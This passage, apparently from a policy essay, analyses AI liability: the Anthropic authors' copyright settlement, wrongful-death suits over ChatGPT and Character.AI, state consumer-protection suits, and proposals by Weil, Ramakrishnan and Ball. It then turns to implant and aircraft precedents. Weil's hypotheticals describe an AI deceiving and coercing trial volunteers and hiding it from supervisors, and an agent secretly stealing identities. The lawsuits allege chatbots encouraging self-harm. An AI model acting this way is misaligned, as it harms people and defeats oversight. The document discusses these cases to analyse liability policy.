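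A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, pointing out that the authors might have lost at trial and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have exceeded constitutional limits on damages.

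Three parties appealed in August, two of them over lawyers' fees. The official settlement site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, nevertheless scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November. These are $2,203.56 per work, usually split equally between the author and publisher. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that about $930 more will follow. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Anthropic must pay the remaining money into the fund within 30 days of its stock-market listing, which took place in mid-November.

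### What Anthropic changed, and when

The clearest change in Anthropic's behaviour came before the lawsuit. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find a new way to get books. Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

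Fear of liability may still have caused this change. Alsup found that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Those reasons could have included statutory damages, but his order doesn't show how much the size of the damages mattered.

The size of statutory damages per work may not have mattered much to developers choosing between buying books and pirating them, because books are cheap. Suppose that buying and scanning a used book costs $15. If damages are $750, buying is cheaper for a developer that sees more than a 2% chance of having to pay them. At $150,000, that threshold falls to 0.01%. The top of the range therefore adds deterrence only for a developer that is almost certain it won't have to pay.

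Anthropic may have felt that certain in 2021, or it may have expected a court to call the downloads fair use. It was also only weeks old when one of its founders downloaded a first, smaller pirated collection in January or February 2021, and it presumably had much more to lose by 2024. The timing fits Shavell's account of firms that can't pay what they owe, but it doesn't prove that this explains the downloads.

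Anthropic also kept the pirated files after it had started to buy books. A plausible explanation is that damages are counted per work, so a company that has copied a work unlawfully owes the same amount however long it keeps the file. The same problem worried the Illinois judges who wanted to count every fingerprint scan as a separate violation. A small penalty for each month that a company keeps a pirated library would give it a reason to delete the files, even if it expected to owe damages for the original download.

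The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its copies from the two collections, except any it must preserve for legal reasons. One objector wanted it to delete its models too, but Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it hadn't trained any commercially released model on either collection. Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of the collections, so both can be true only if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

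The case gives developers little reason to buy licences for training, because under Alsup's ruling they can buy a used copy of a book, scan it and train on it without the author's permission. The author receives nothing from the sale. Alsup does mention a licensing agreement between another large technology company and a major publisher, but no evidence links it to the threat of damages. A developer that thought American law too strict might also train in a country with looser copyright rules.

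It is harder to tell whether developers now disclose less about their training data. In April 2025 Anthropic took back a spreadsheet that the authors' lawyers already had, which showed what data it had used to train various models. Alsup criticised the company for withholding evidence. A dispute inside a lawsuit is weak evidence of what companies tell the public, but developers do have an incentive to disclose less. The class covered the two collections for which Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers, and left out a smaller one. A cautious lawyer could well advise a developer to keep and publish fewer records, which would make it harder for outsiders to study how a model's training data affects its behaviour.

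Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and seven more versions by June 2025, so the lawsuit evidently didn't stop it from releasing models. It had no obvious reason to postpone them, because a company owes the same damages for a pirated book whether it trains ten models on it or none.

### Did the size of the threat force a settlement?

After Alsup certified the class, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review his decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) quotes the company's complaint of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits". Law360 reports that Anthropic put its possible liability at hundreds of billions of dollars and said it might be unable to post an appeal bond. A defendant that loses at trial normally has to post a bond to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal. Without one, a company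 could go bankrupt over a verdict that a higher court would have overturned.

The industry group TechNet (2025) supported the petition, as expected. Support from the Authors Alliance (2025) is more telling, because many of its members probably belonged to the class and stood to receive money. It argued that a forced settlement would leave important questions about AI and copyright without a proper answer. Anthropic settled within weeks, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to hear the appeal.

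The theory of settlement pressure predicts this sequence, but one would also expect it from a defendant with a bad case. Alsup had already rejected the fair-use defence for the pirated library on the evidence before him, and he later wrote that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading". Anthropic knew that the collections were pirated. A company in that position might reasonably settle a claim of any size.

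It is hard to tell from the price how much each of the two explanations accounts for. If Anthropic was sure to lose and expected to pay the ordinary minimum of $362 million, a chance of about 1.6% of paying the maximum of $72.4 billion instead would make $1.5 billion a fair price. If the most it could realistically lose was $15 billion, that chance would have to be about 8%. Alternatively, Anthropic may have expected a jury to award around $3,000 per work, an unremarkable figure in a range that goes up to $30,000. The weakness of its defence probably explains why it settled at all, and the threat of a much larger verdict probably explains a good part of the price.

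The claim that firms settle "whatever the merits" is also too strong for this case. Anthropic asked for an early ruling on fair use, its most important argument, and won on training before Alsup certified any class. The Authors Alliance was right about the lack of appellate review, since the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could consider either part of the ruling. The decision on training binds only the three authors who brought the suit.

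Some smaller lawsuits may provide a better test. Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement, and about 100 of them, both authors and publishers, have sued Anthropic separately. Even if the owners of all 1,802 works sued and won $150,000 for each, the total would be about $270 million. Anthropic could pay that, and could presumably get an appeal bond for it. If it fights these cases to a verdict, that would suggest it settled the class action more because of its size than because of the strength of the claims. Settling them for a similar amount per work would weaken the pressure argument.

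Rights-holders can answer that the threat of smaller sums hadn't worked. Anthropic could have paid the ordinary price of a book and chose not to, and it kept the pirated copies after it had come to doubt their legality. This shows that the company disregarded a known legal risk, but not quite that it would have disregarded a small penalty actually imposed on it.

A better argument for adding up the claims is that almost nobody would have brought one alone. The authors' lawyers reported more than 22,000 hours of work at rates of up to $2,250 an hour, so one hour could cost three times the minimum award for a book. Martínez-Olguín awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million, less than 7% of the fund. Without the class action, Anthropic would probably have faced a few lawsuits from its richest victims and paid nothing for most of the books.

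TechNet also warned that class certification would discourage investment in American AI companies, but Anthropic listed its shares just over a year after the settlement. A smaller developer with the same seven million files might not have survived. Investors may now look more closely at where a company got its data.

### Liability for inputs and the safety of outputs

Alsup described the case as one about "AI inputs, not AI outputs". Anthropic owed money because of how it had obtained its books, and it would have owed the same amount however often Claude gave harmful answers. Spending on safety training would not have reduced the number of books counted.

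Developers can also control inputs much more easily than outputs. A developer can completely avoid liability for pirating a book by buying a copy, much as an Illinois employer could avoid liability under the state's biometric privacy law by getting a signature. Very large damages per work can therefore lead a developer to change suppliers and keep training models, whereas equally large penalties per output might lead it to withdraw a feature.

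The fair use ruling on training did reward one precaution against infringing outputs. Anthropic used software to filter what users asked and what Claude replied, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup relied on this when he held that training was fair use, and said the case would be different if any had. A developer that wants the same protection has a reason to stop its model from reciting books, but the ruling gives it no extra reason to stop the model from giving dangerous advice. The settlement leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude produces, and in such a case better filters could directly reduce the number of works Anthropic had to pay for.

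## Negligence and product-defect lawsuits over chatbots

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT told him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Copyright law gives AI developers a reason to filter what their chatbots reproduce.

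The Raines are suing under ordinary tort law, so a developer's expected damages depend on how many people its chatbot injures and how many of them can prove it, not on how many harmful answers it gives.

### What a family has to prove

A family suing for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of injury that the law compensates.

Duty is harder to establish when the victim never used the chatbot. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

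To prove breach, the family must identify something a reasonable developer would have done, such as ending the conversation or testing how the model behaves after hundreds of messages. It must then prove that this precaution would probably have prevented the death. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own decision, which can release a careless defendant from liability, though states recognize different exceptions.

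OpenAI's defence against the Raines focuses on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI says that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. Neither point is decisive, because a defendant generally can't escape liability on the ground that the victim was unusually vulnerable, and the referrals may have done little good if the same chatbot was also coaching him, as his parents allege.

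Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Causation may be easier for his family to prove than for the man with bipolar disorder in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), since mania can recur without any chatbot.

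Statistics about users in general would be of limited help in proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 people in a vulnerable group would die by suicide each year without the chatbot, and that a careless design raises this to 30. The design causes a third of the deaths, but any particular death would more likely than not have happened anyway. If families had only these figures, all of them would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for ten extra deaths. If the design raised the number to 50, all 50 families could win, and the developer would then pay for 20 deaths that would have happened anyway. Chat logs should reduce this problem, because they give a court much better evidence about the individual than it usually has.

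Most of these families also claim that the chatbot's design was defective. They still have to prove causation, but a design claim can make the rest of their case easier. In California, a jury may find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family proves that the design caused the injury, the company has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

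National Law Review notes that this is difficult to apply to language models, because developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to particular programming, which leaves no specific defect to fix and no alternative design to compare. Plaintiffs can largely avoid this problem by criticising the product built around the model, for example for lacking an age check or a cut-off for conversations about suicide. The Raines' point about copyright helps here, because a working filter for song lyrics is some evidence that OpenAI could have built one for self-harm.

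### Garcia and Raine in court

The first major case of this kind began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI. Suing Google made sense because a start-up might not be able to pay a large award.

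Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, which could have defeated the claims however careless the company had been. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument, but only "at this stage", so the company could have raised it again (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman's blog). According to MTSU, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech and let the claims against Google continue. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

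Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that a chatbot is a product. Mondaq calls the question open, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a court treating the chatbot as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The second reading is closer to what Conway wrote, but she was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

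She didn't have to rule on anything further, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms are secret, so other developers can't use them to estimate how much they would have to pay over a similar death.

The Raines' case against OpenAI, filed on 26 August 2025, has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed to group 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives details of eight. Five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in four, the plaintiffs argue that breaking a law is itself proof of negligence. Mondaq noted early in 2026 that the court hadn't resolved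 duty, defect or causation in the Raines' case.

Two lawsuits deal separately with harm to a chatbot user and harm to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case is about whether it contributed to his. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April the federal judge refused to wait for the state case because he doubted that it would settle every issue in the federal one.

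A verdict against social media companies suggests that lawyers may be giving too much attention to whether chatbots count as products. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs' product claims never reached the jury, because the court held that the platforms weren't products. The families suing OpenAI could likewise win on negligence even if a court holds that its chatbot isn't a product.

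### The states sue OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, after the state's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. Shareholders and customers often bear the cost of penalties on companies, a weakness that a judgment against an executive would avoid.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The states rely on consumer-protection laws instead of negligence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

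The states have a considerable advantage over the families because a state that proves OpenAI misled consumers about safety usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It can also seek civil penalties, whose total will depend on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT among the states' other demands. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values, a demand that has little to do with the injuries they allege.

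Liability for deception doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer. A company can reduce this liability by improving the product, but also by adding warnings or making fewer claims about safety. Changing what it says is much cheaper than improving the product, and could leave the public knowing less about the precautions a developer takes.

OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. These figures are relevant to the product's benefits, but readers can learn little from the average about the few who talk to it for hours. The company also wants rules to cover the whole industry. This is partly self-interest, but a rule for one company could send its teenage users to a competitor.

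### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their chatbots repeatedly while these suits were under way.

| Date | Change | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a pop-up pointing users to a suicide helpline | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue |
| Early August 2025 | ChatGPT starts reminding users to take breaks | News reports about delusional users |
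| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines' suit in August; a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | Several suits; a new California law on companion chatbots |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT starts estimating users' ages | More suits; the California law takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Suits that blame GPT-4o; newer models available |
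| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June; Meta's $18 billion settlement with the states |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it wanted to improve, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. It announced parental controls a week later. The post mentioned recent cases of people in crisis but didn't present the changes as a response to the lawsuit. The break reminders came three weeks before the suit, so the suit can't have caused them.

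Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, rather than the lawsuits, as its reasons for banning open-ended chats for minors. After the settlement, the company and the families' lawyers promised in a joint statement to keep working on young people's safety. The ban was in force before the settlement, so the settlement terms can't explain it, although the pending suits might.

Publicity and new laws explain companies' safety changes at least as plausibly as the lawsuits do, and a company might have made most of these changes even if it didn't expect to lose in court. Garcia warned in Senate testimony (2025) that chatbots' memory builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids", and OpenAI announced its plans to estimate users' ages the same day. California's law, signed a month later, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind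 minors to take breaks.

But these causes are connected to the lawsuits. Garcia and the Raines drew national attention to their sons' conversations by suing, and Ramakrishnan notes that legislatures writing AI liability laws have mostly had harms like chatbot-induced suicides in mind. The suits may therefore have influenced developers more through publicity and legislation than through expected damages.

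OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is weak evidence that lawsuits deter developers. Several plaintiffs blame this model. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which McGuireWoods (2025) describes, the family of a 23-year-old alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself after its upgrade to GPT-4o. But OpenAI had first removed the model in early August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days because they complained. When it withdrew GPT-4o again, it said that few people still chose it. Companies routinely retire old models, and the lawsuits may at most have made OpenAI less willing to keep this one.

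OpenAI mostly took more care, keeping its teenage users and adding controls, while Character.AI stopped offering its main feature to minors. The economic model predicts this difference if intimate role-play with teenagers is hard to make safe. A chatbot that helps with homework can refuse to discuss suicide methods and remain useful, but a company can't easily remove emotional attachment from a product built around it.

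In at least one case, a court ordered a developer to restrict a user's access. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. The judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied only to that user and did not require changes to the chatbot.

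### Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should pay for the harm they cause regardless of fault. This rule would encourage new precautions and spare courts from deciding how much care is reasonable in a highly technical field. The Raines would still have to prove causation, which is probably the hardest part of their case.

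Since no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owns, Weil would charge developers for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. If the jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is

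0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

and each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The punitive damages in this example are 200 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court has suggested that even four times may be close to the constitutional limit. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement.

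The jury's estimate is a more serious problem. If the jury put the risk at 2% instead of 0.2%, the developer would owe $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing catastrophic risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who would prefer a regulator's estimate. But a developer has to predict the jury's figure before it deploys the system, when it can't know how the system will fail or whom the jury will believe.

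A punitive award also has to account for dangerous systems that never cause a smaller accident. If only one in ten systems like this one has a smaller accident that reveals the danger and leads to a lawsuit, an award of $2 billion has an expected value of $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to correct for this, which many developers couldn't pay. Weil concedes that the method fails if such accidents are unlikely, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

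Weil would also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't convince an insurer to cover a model, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't deploy it. The requirement would help with developers that are poor or reckless, but it would give insurers something close to a regulator's veto. If insurers couldn't estimate the risk at all, they might refuse to cover useful models too.

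### Negligence with easier proof

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove in some cases. One AI model can give advice, write software and act as an agent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence applies to all of these uses without a court having to decide whether the model is a product, and that it lets courts consider benefits that developers don't get paid for.

Weil's best reply is that if AI produces benefits that developers don't collect, the government can subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers impose uncompensated risks on other people. This is right in principle, but it works in practice only if the subsidies are much better targeted than usual, because a general subsidy for AI research wouldn't save a particular feature that users value but hardly pay for.

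Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, developers would owe a duty to avoid financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing serious wrongdoing. This could help users who developed delusions but suffered no physical injury. Second, victims could take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Many states make it a crime to encourage someone to kill themselves, so a chat log showing such encouragement might be enough to get a family's case to a jury.

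This comes fairly close to a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities to do so. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that a human who did this would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care, so the disagreement matters most when a careful developer's model causes serious harm.

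Ramakrishnan thinks neither kind of liability is enough, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That information is useful to parents and researchers, but the family's lawyers can also use it against OpenAI. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts need to check how developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

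### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers choose to have private bodies inspect them. The government would authorise and oversee several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of inspection. A developer that met the bodies' heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models.

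Ball assumes that government regulators can't adapt fast enough to AI and that ordinary tort law is too unpredictable to replace them. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball points out that judges, juries and scholars built America's system of strict liability largely without a legislative vote, and could extend it to AI in the same way. A developer worried about such an extension might accept tougher inspections in return for certainty.

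The protection Ball proposes might not cover many of the current suits. The claim over the Florida State shooting concerns misuse by a user, but most of the families complain about what ChatGPT itself said. OpenAI has argued that Raine misused the chatbot, so courts would have to decide what counts as misuse. The states' suits could continue either way, because Ball's proposal would not change consumer-protection law.

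A third party injured by a certified developer's customer would lose more. They never agreed to the arrangement and could sue only the customer, who may have no money. Ball could answer that good inspections prevent more injuries than lawsuits do, but that is true only if the inspectors are strict, and developers would choose and presumably pay them. Ball includes safeguards to keep inspectors from competing by lowering their standards. An insurance fund for injured third parties would be a useful addition.

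The proposal also needs a credible threat of liability. If developers expect to win nearly every suit or settle it cheaply, protection from liability is worth little, and few would accept stricter inspections to get it. A few large verdicts for families would therefore make Ball's proposal more attractive to developers.

### Should the developer or the operator pay?

When a professional relies on a chatbot's mistake and harms a client, the law could make either the professional or the developer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares these two rules in a model where an operator, such as a doctor, uses an AI system to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The system is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check a recommendation, which reveals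 some hallucinations but not all.

Suppose an operation is worth $20,000 to the doctor but has a 40% chance of doing $100,000 of harm to the patient. Without more information, the doctor shouldn't operate. An AI system that advises the doctor is reliable 60% of the time, so its recommendation is right 80% of the time. Checking the recommendation costs $2,000 and catches half of all hallucinations.

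If the doctor is liable, it is in the doctor's interest to check every recommendation to operate. After subtracting the harm and the cost of checking, the system is worth about $4,080 per patient. If the developer is liable and the doctor doesn't care about reputation, the doctor operates whenever the system recommends it, without checking, and the system is worth $3,200 per patient.

But operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the system. Customers can't observe its reliability before they buy, so the developer can't charge more for making it better. If the developer is liable and nobody checks, its expected damages per patient are

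q × H × (1 − ρ)/2

where q is the probability that the operation would do harm and H is the size of the harm. In the example, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer $200 per patient and is worth $220 to society. Raising reliability from 60% to just over 64% would make up for the lost checking, apart from the cost of the improvement. Whether developer liability is better therefore depends largely on how cheaply the developer can make that improvement.

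Operator liability leads to useful checking only when the system's reliability is within a certain range. In the example, a liable doctor ignores the system if it is less than about 36% reliable, checks it between 36% and 77%, and trusts it without checking above 77%. The doctor would never check it if checking cost more than $5,000. Once a system is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile, operator liability loses its main advantage, and De Chiara and colleagues find that making the developer liable is better. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

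Some of their results are less intuitive. A somewhat better system can make things worse if it leads operators to stop checking too early. When the developer is liable, better checking can also make the system less reliable, because operators catch more of its mistakes and the developer, who then pays for fewer of them, has less reason to prevent them. A doctor who cares a great deal about reputation may also be too cautious when the developer is liable, and avoid a risky treatment that they would have checked and then used if they were liable.

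A compromise would make the developer liable if the operator had checked the recommendation, and the operator liable otherwise. This leaves fewer situations in which pure operator liability is the better rule, but a court would need reliable evidence that the operator had really checked.

In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, moving existing liability from firms to the provider changed only the price. Here, by contrast, customers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so developers may sometimes want to accept liability. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output could work as a commitment to invest in avoiding infringement.

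The argument for operator liability is weak in the cases of Raine and Habib. OpenAI both developed ChatGPT and supplied it to them, and a teenager in distress can't be expected to check a chatbot's claims as a doctor would. Parental controls shift some of this checking to parents, who can help only if they know about the conversations.

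## Product liability in medical implants and small aircraft

Two older American industries provide evidence of how liability changes an industry over ten years or more. The lawsuits over chatbots are too recent for this. Makers of medical implants lost many suppliers in the early 1990s after a wave of lawsuits, and makers of small aircraft gained protection in 1994 from lawsuits over old planes. In both cases, liability changed abruptly for some products but not for similar ones, so economists could compare the two groups.

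### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants had passed government review in 1983 and surgeons liked them, but several years later many of them broke up or damaged the bone around them. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

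Lawsuits over silicone breast implants hit other suppliers at about the same time. Sales of polymers for implants were only 0.005% of sales to other industries, so suppliers had little reason to accept the risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, and DuPont announced in January 1993 that it would phase out such sales within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mostly because they feared lawsuits.

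A company may therefore leave a market even if it expects to win in court. A cap on damages would have helped DuPont little, because its main problem was the cost of defending lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose that the most implant makers would pay for a batch of polymer varies evenly from $0 to $100. If the polymer costs nothing to make, the supplier earns the most by charging $50, and half of the implant makers buy. If the supplier also expects $40 of liability per batch, the best price is $70, and only 30% buy. If expected liability exceeds $100 per batch, no price is profitable and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. It keeps its much larger business with other customers, such as car makers, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new polymers. The implant makers lose their material and have less reason to develop new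 implants.

### How much innovation the industry lost

To test this, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Their data cover 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow categories. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the products that had failed couldn't account for the result. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant categories averaged about one patent a year each, 36% below the 1.54 they would have averaged had they kept pace with other devices.

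American companies' implant patents fell considerably more than those of foreign companies. Foreign companies faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. The difference is evidence against two other explanations for the decline, that patients became afraid of implants or that implant makers feared being sued themselves. The number of implant operations doesn't seem to have dropped either.

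The timing fits this explanation less well, because patenting began to fall in 1990, two years before Dow withdrew and three years before DuPont did. Implant makers may have anticipated the shortage, but some of the early fall could have had another cause. The gap in 1995 was about four times as large as in 1990, so most of it developed while suppliers were leaving.

Implant patenting fell at companies of every size, though less at the six largest. It fell among the most cited patents as well as the least cited, so the lost patents included valuable ones. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. The lawsuits targeted the polymer suppliers, but Galasso and Luo found no decline in new patents on the polymers themselves, even at DuPont. Almost all of the lost innovation was by the suppliers' customers, the implant makers.

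Galasso and Luo value the missing devices at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. These figures are rough and don't fully account for the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Surgeons' early enthusiasm for Vitek's product suggests that a frequently cited patent can still lead to a dangerous implant.

### The 1998 law that protected suppliers

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects a company that supplies materials or components for implants if the company takes no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what it supplies isn't defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss it from a case before it has spent years on its defence. By 2016 suppliers had used the law in five cases and won them all.

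Four or five years after the law passed, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It didn't rise above that level, so the missing inventions seem to have been lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo call this part of their work illustrative, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. The recovery is consistent with the law having worked, but is much weaker evidence than the earlier comparison.

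### Would an AI model provider do the same?

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model resembles DuPont. The same model goes into many products, the provider may know little about most of them, and a start-up that builds a therapy chatbot on it might have no money when a victim sues. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face this problem. If it does, heavy liability might not change the provider's own research but might lead it to refuse a few risky kinds of customer. Counting only new models would not reveal this effect, because the lost products would be ones that customers would have built.

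In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, a provider that takes over liability from its customers charges them more. Most polymer suppliers didn't do this. Negotiating with many small buyers would probably have cost more than the sales were worth, and nobody could agree on how large the risk was. A small implant maker could promise to cover its supplier's legal costs, but the promise would be worthless if the implant maker went bankrupt. An AI provider can change its prices and terms for thousands of customers at once, so withdrawal should be less common.

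The comparison is also weaker because many AI providers earn much of their revenue from selling access to their models, so they can't give up all their customers to avoid liability as easily as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. They could still stop selling to one small group, such as makers of AI toys.

The most important difference between DuPont and an AI provider is control. DuPont's polymer wasn't defective, and once DuPont had sold it, the company could do nothing more to make a jaw implant safer. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, retrain the model and cut off a reckless customer. The harmful words or pictures also come from the model. Liability can therefore lead an AI provider to take more care, whereas DuPont's real choice was whether to sell. A provider that publishes its weights is closer to DuPont's position, since it can't control what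 others do with them.

Legislatures shouldn't simply copy the 1998 law for AI. Under that law, a supplier loses its protection if it helps test the implant, so a similar rule would give an AI provider a reason not to help a hospital or toy maker test a product for safety. It would make more sense to protect providers that offer such help and fix the faults it uncovers.

### How much did lawsuits shrink aircraft production?

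American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in the mid-1980s, and Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991.

The aircraft manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Thousands of their planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, so a crash could lead to a claim over a design several decades old. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributed a 90% fall in sales of new planes to that increase.

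The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for accidents involving planes more than 18 years old. AVweb's *GARA* explains that the act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that don't fly scheduled services, and that a new part starts its own 18-year period. A manufacturer gets no protection if it knowingly hid information from the Federal Aviation Administration. People who weren't on board can also still sue, which is sensible because someone on the ground can't make a flight safer.

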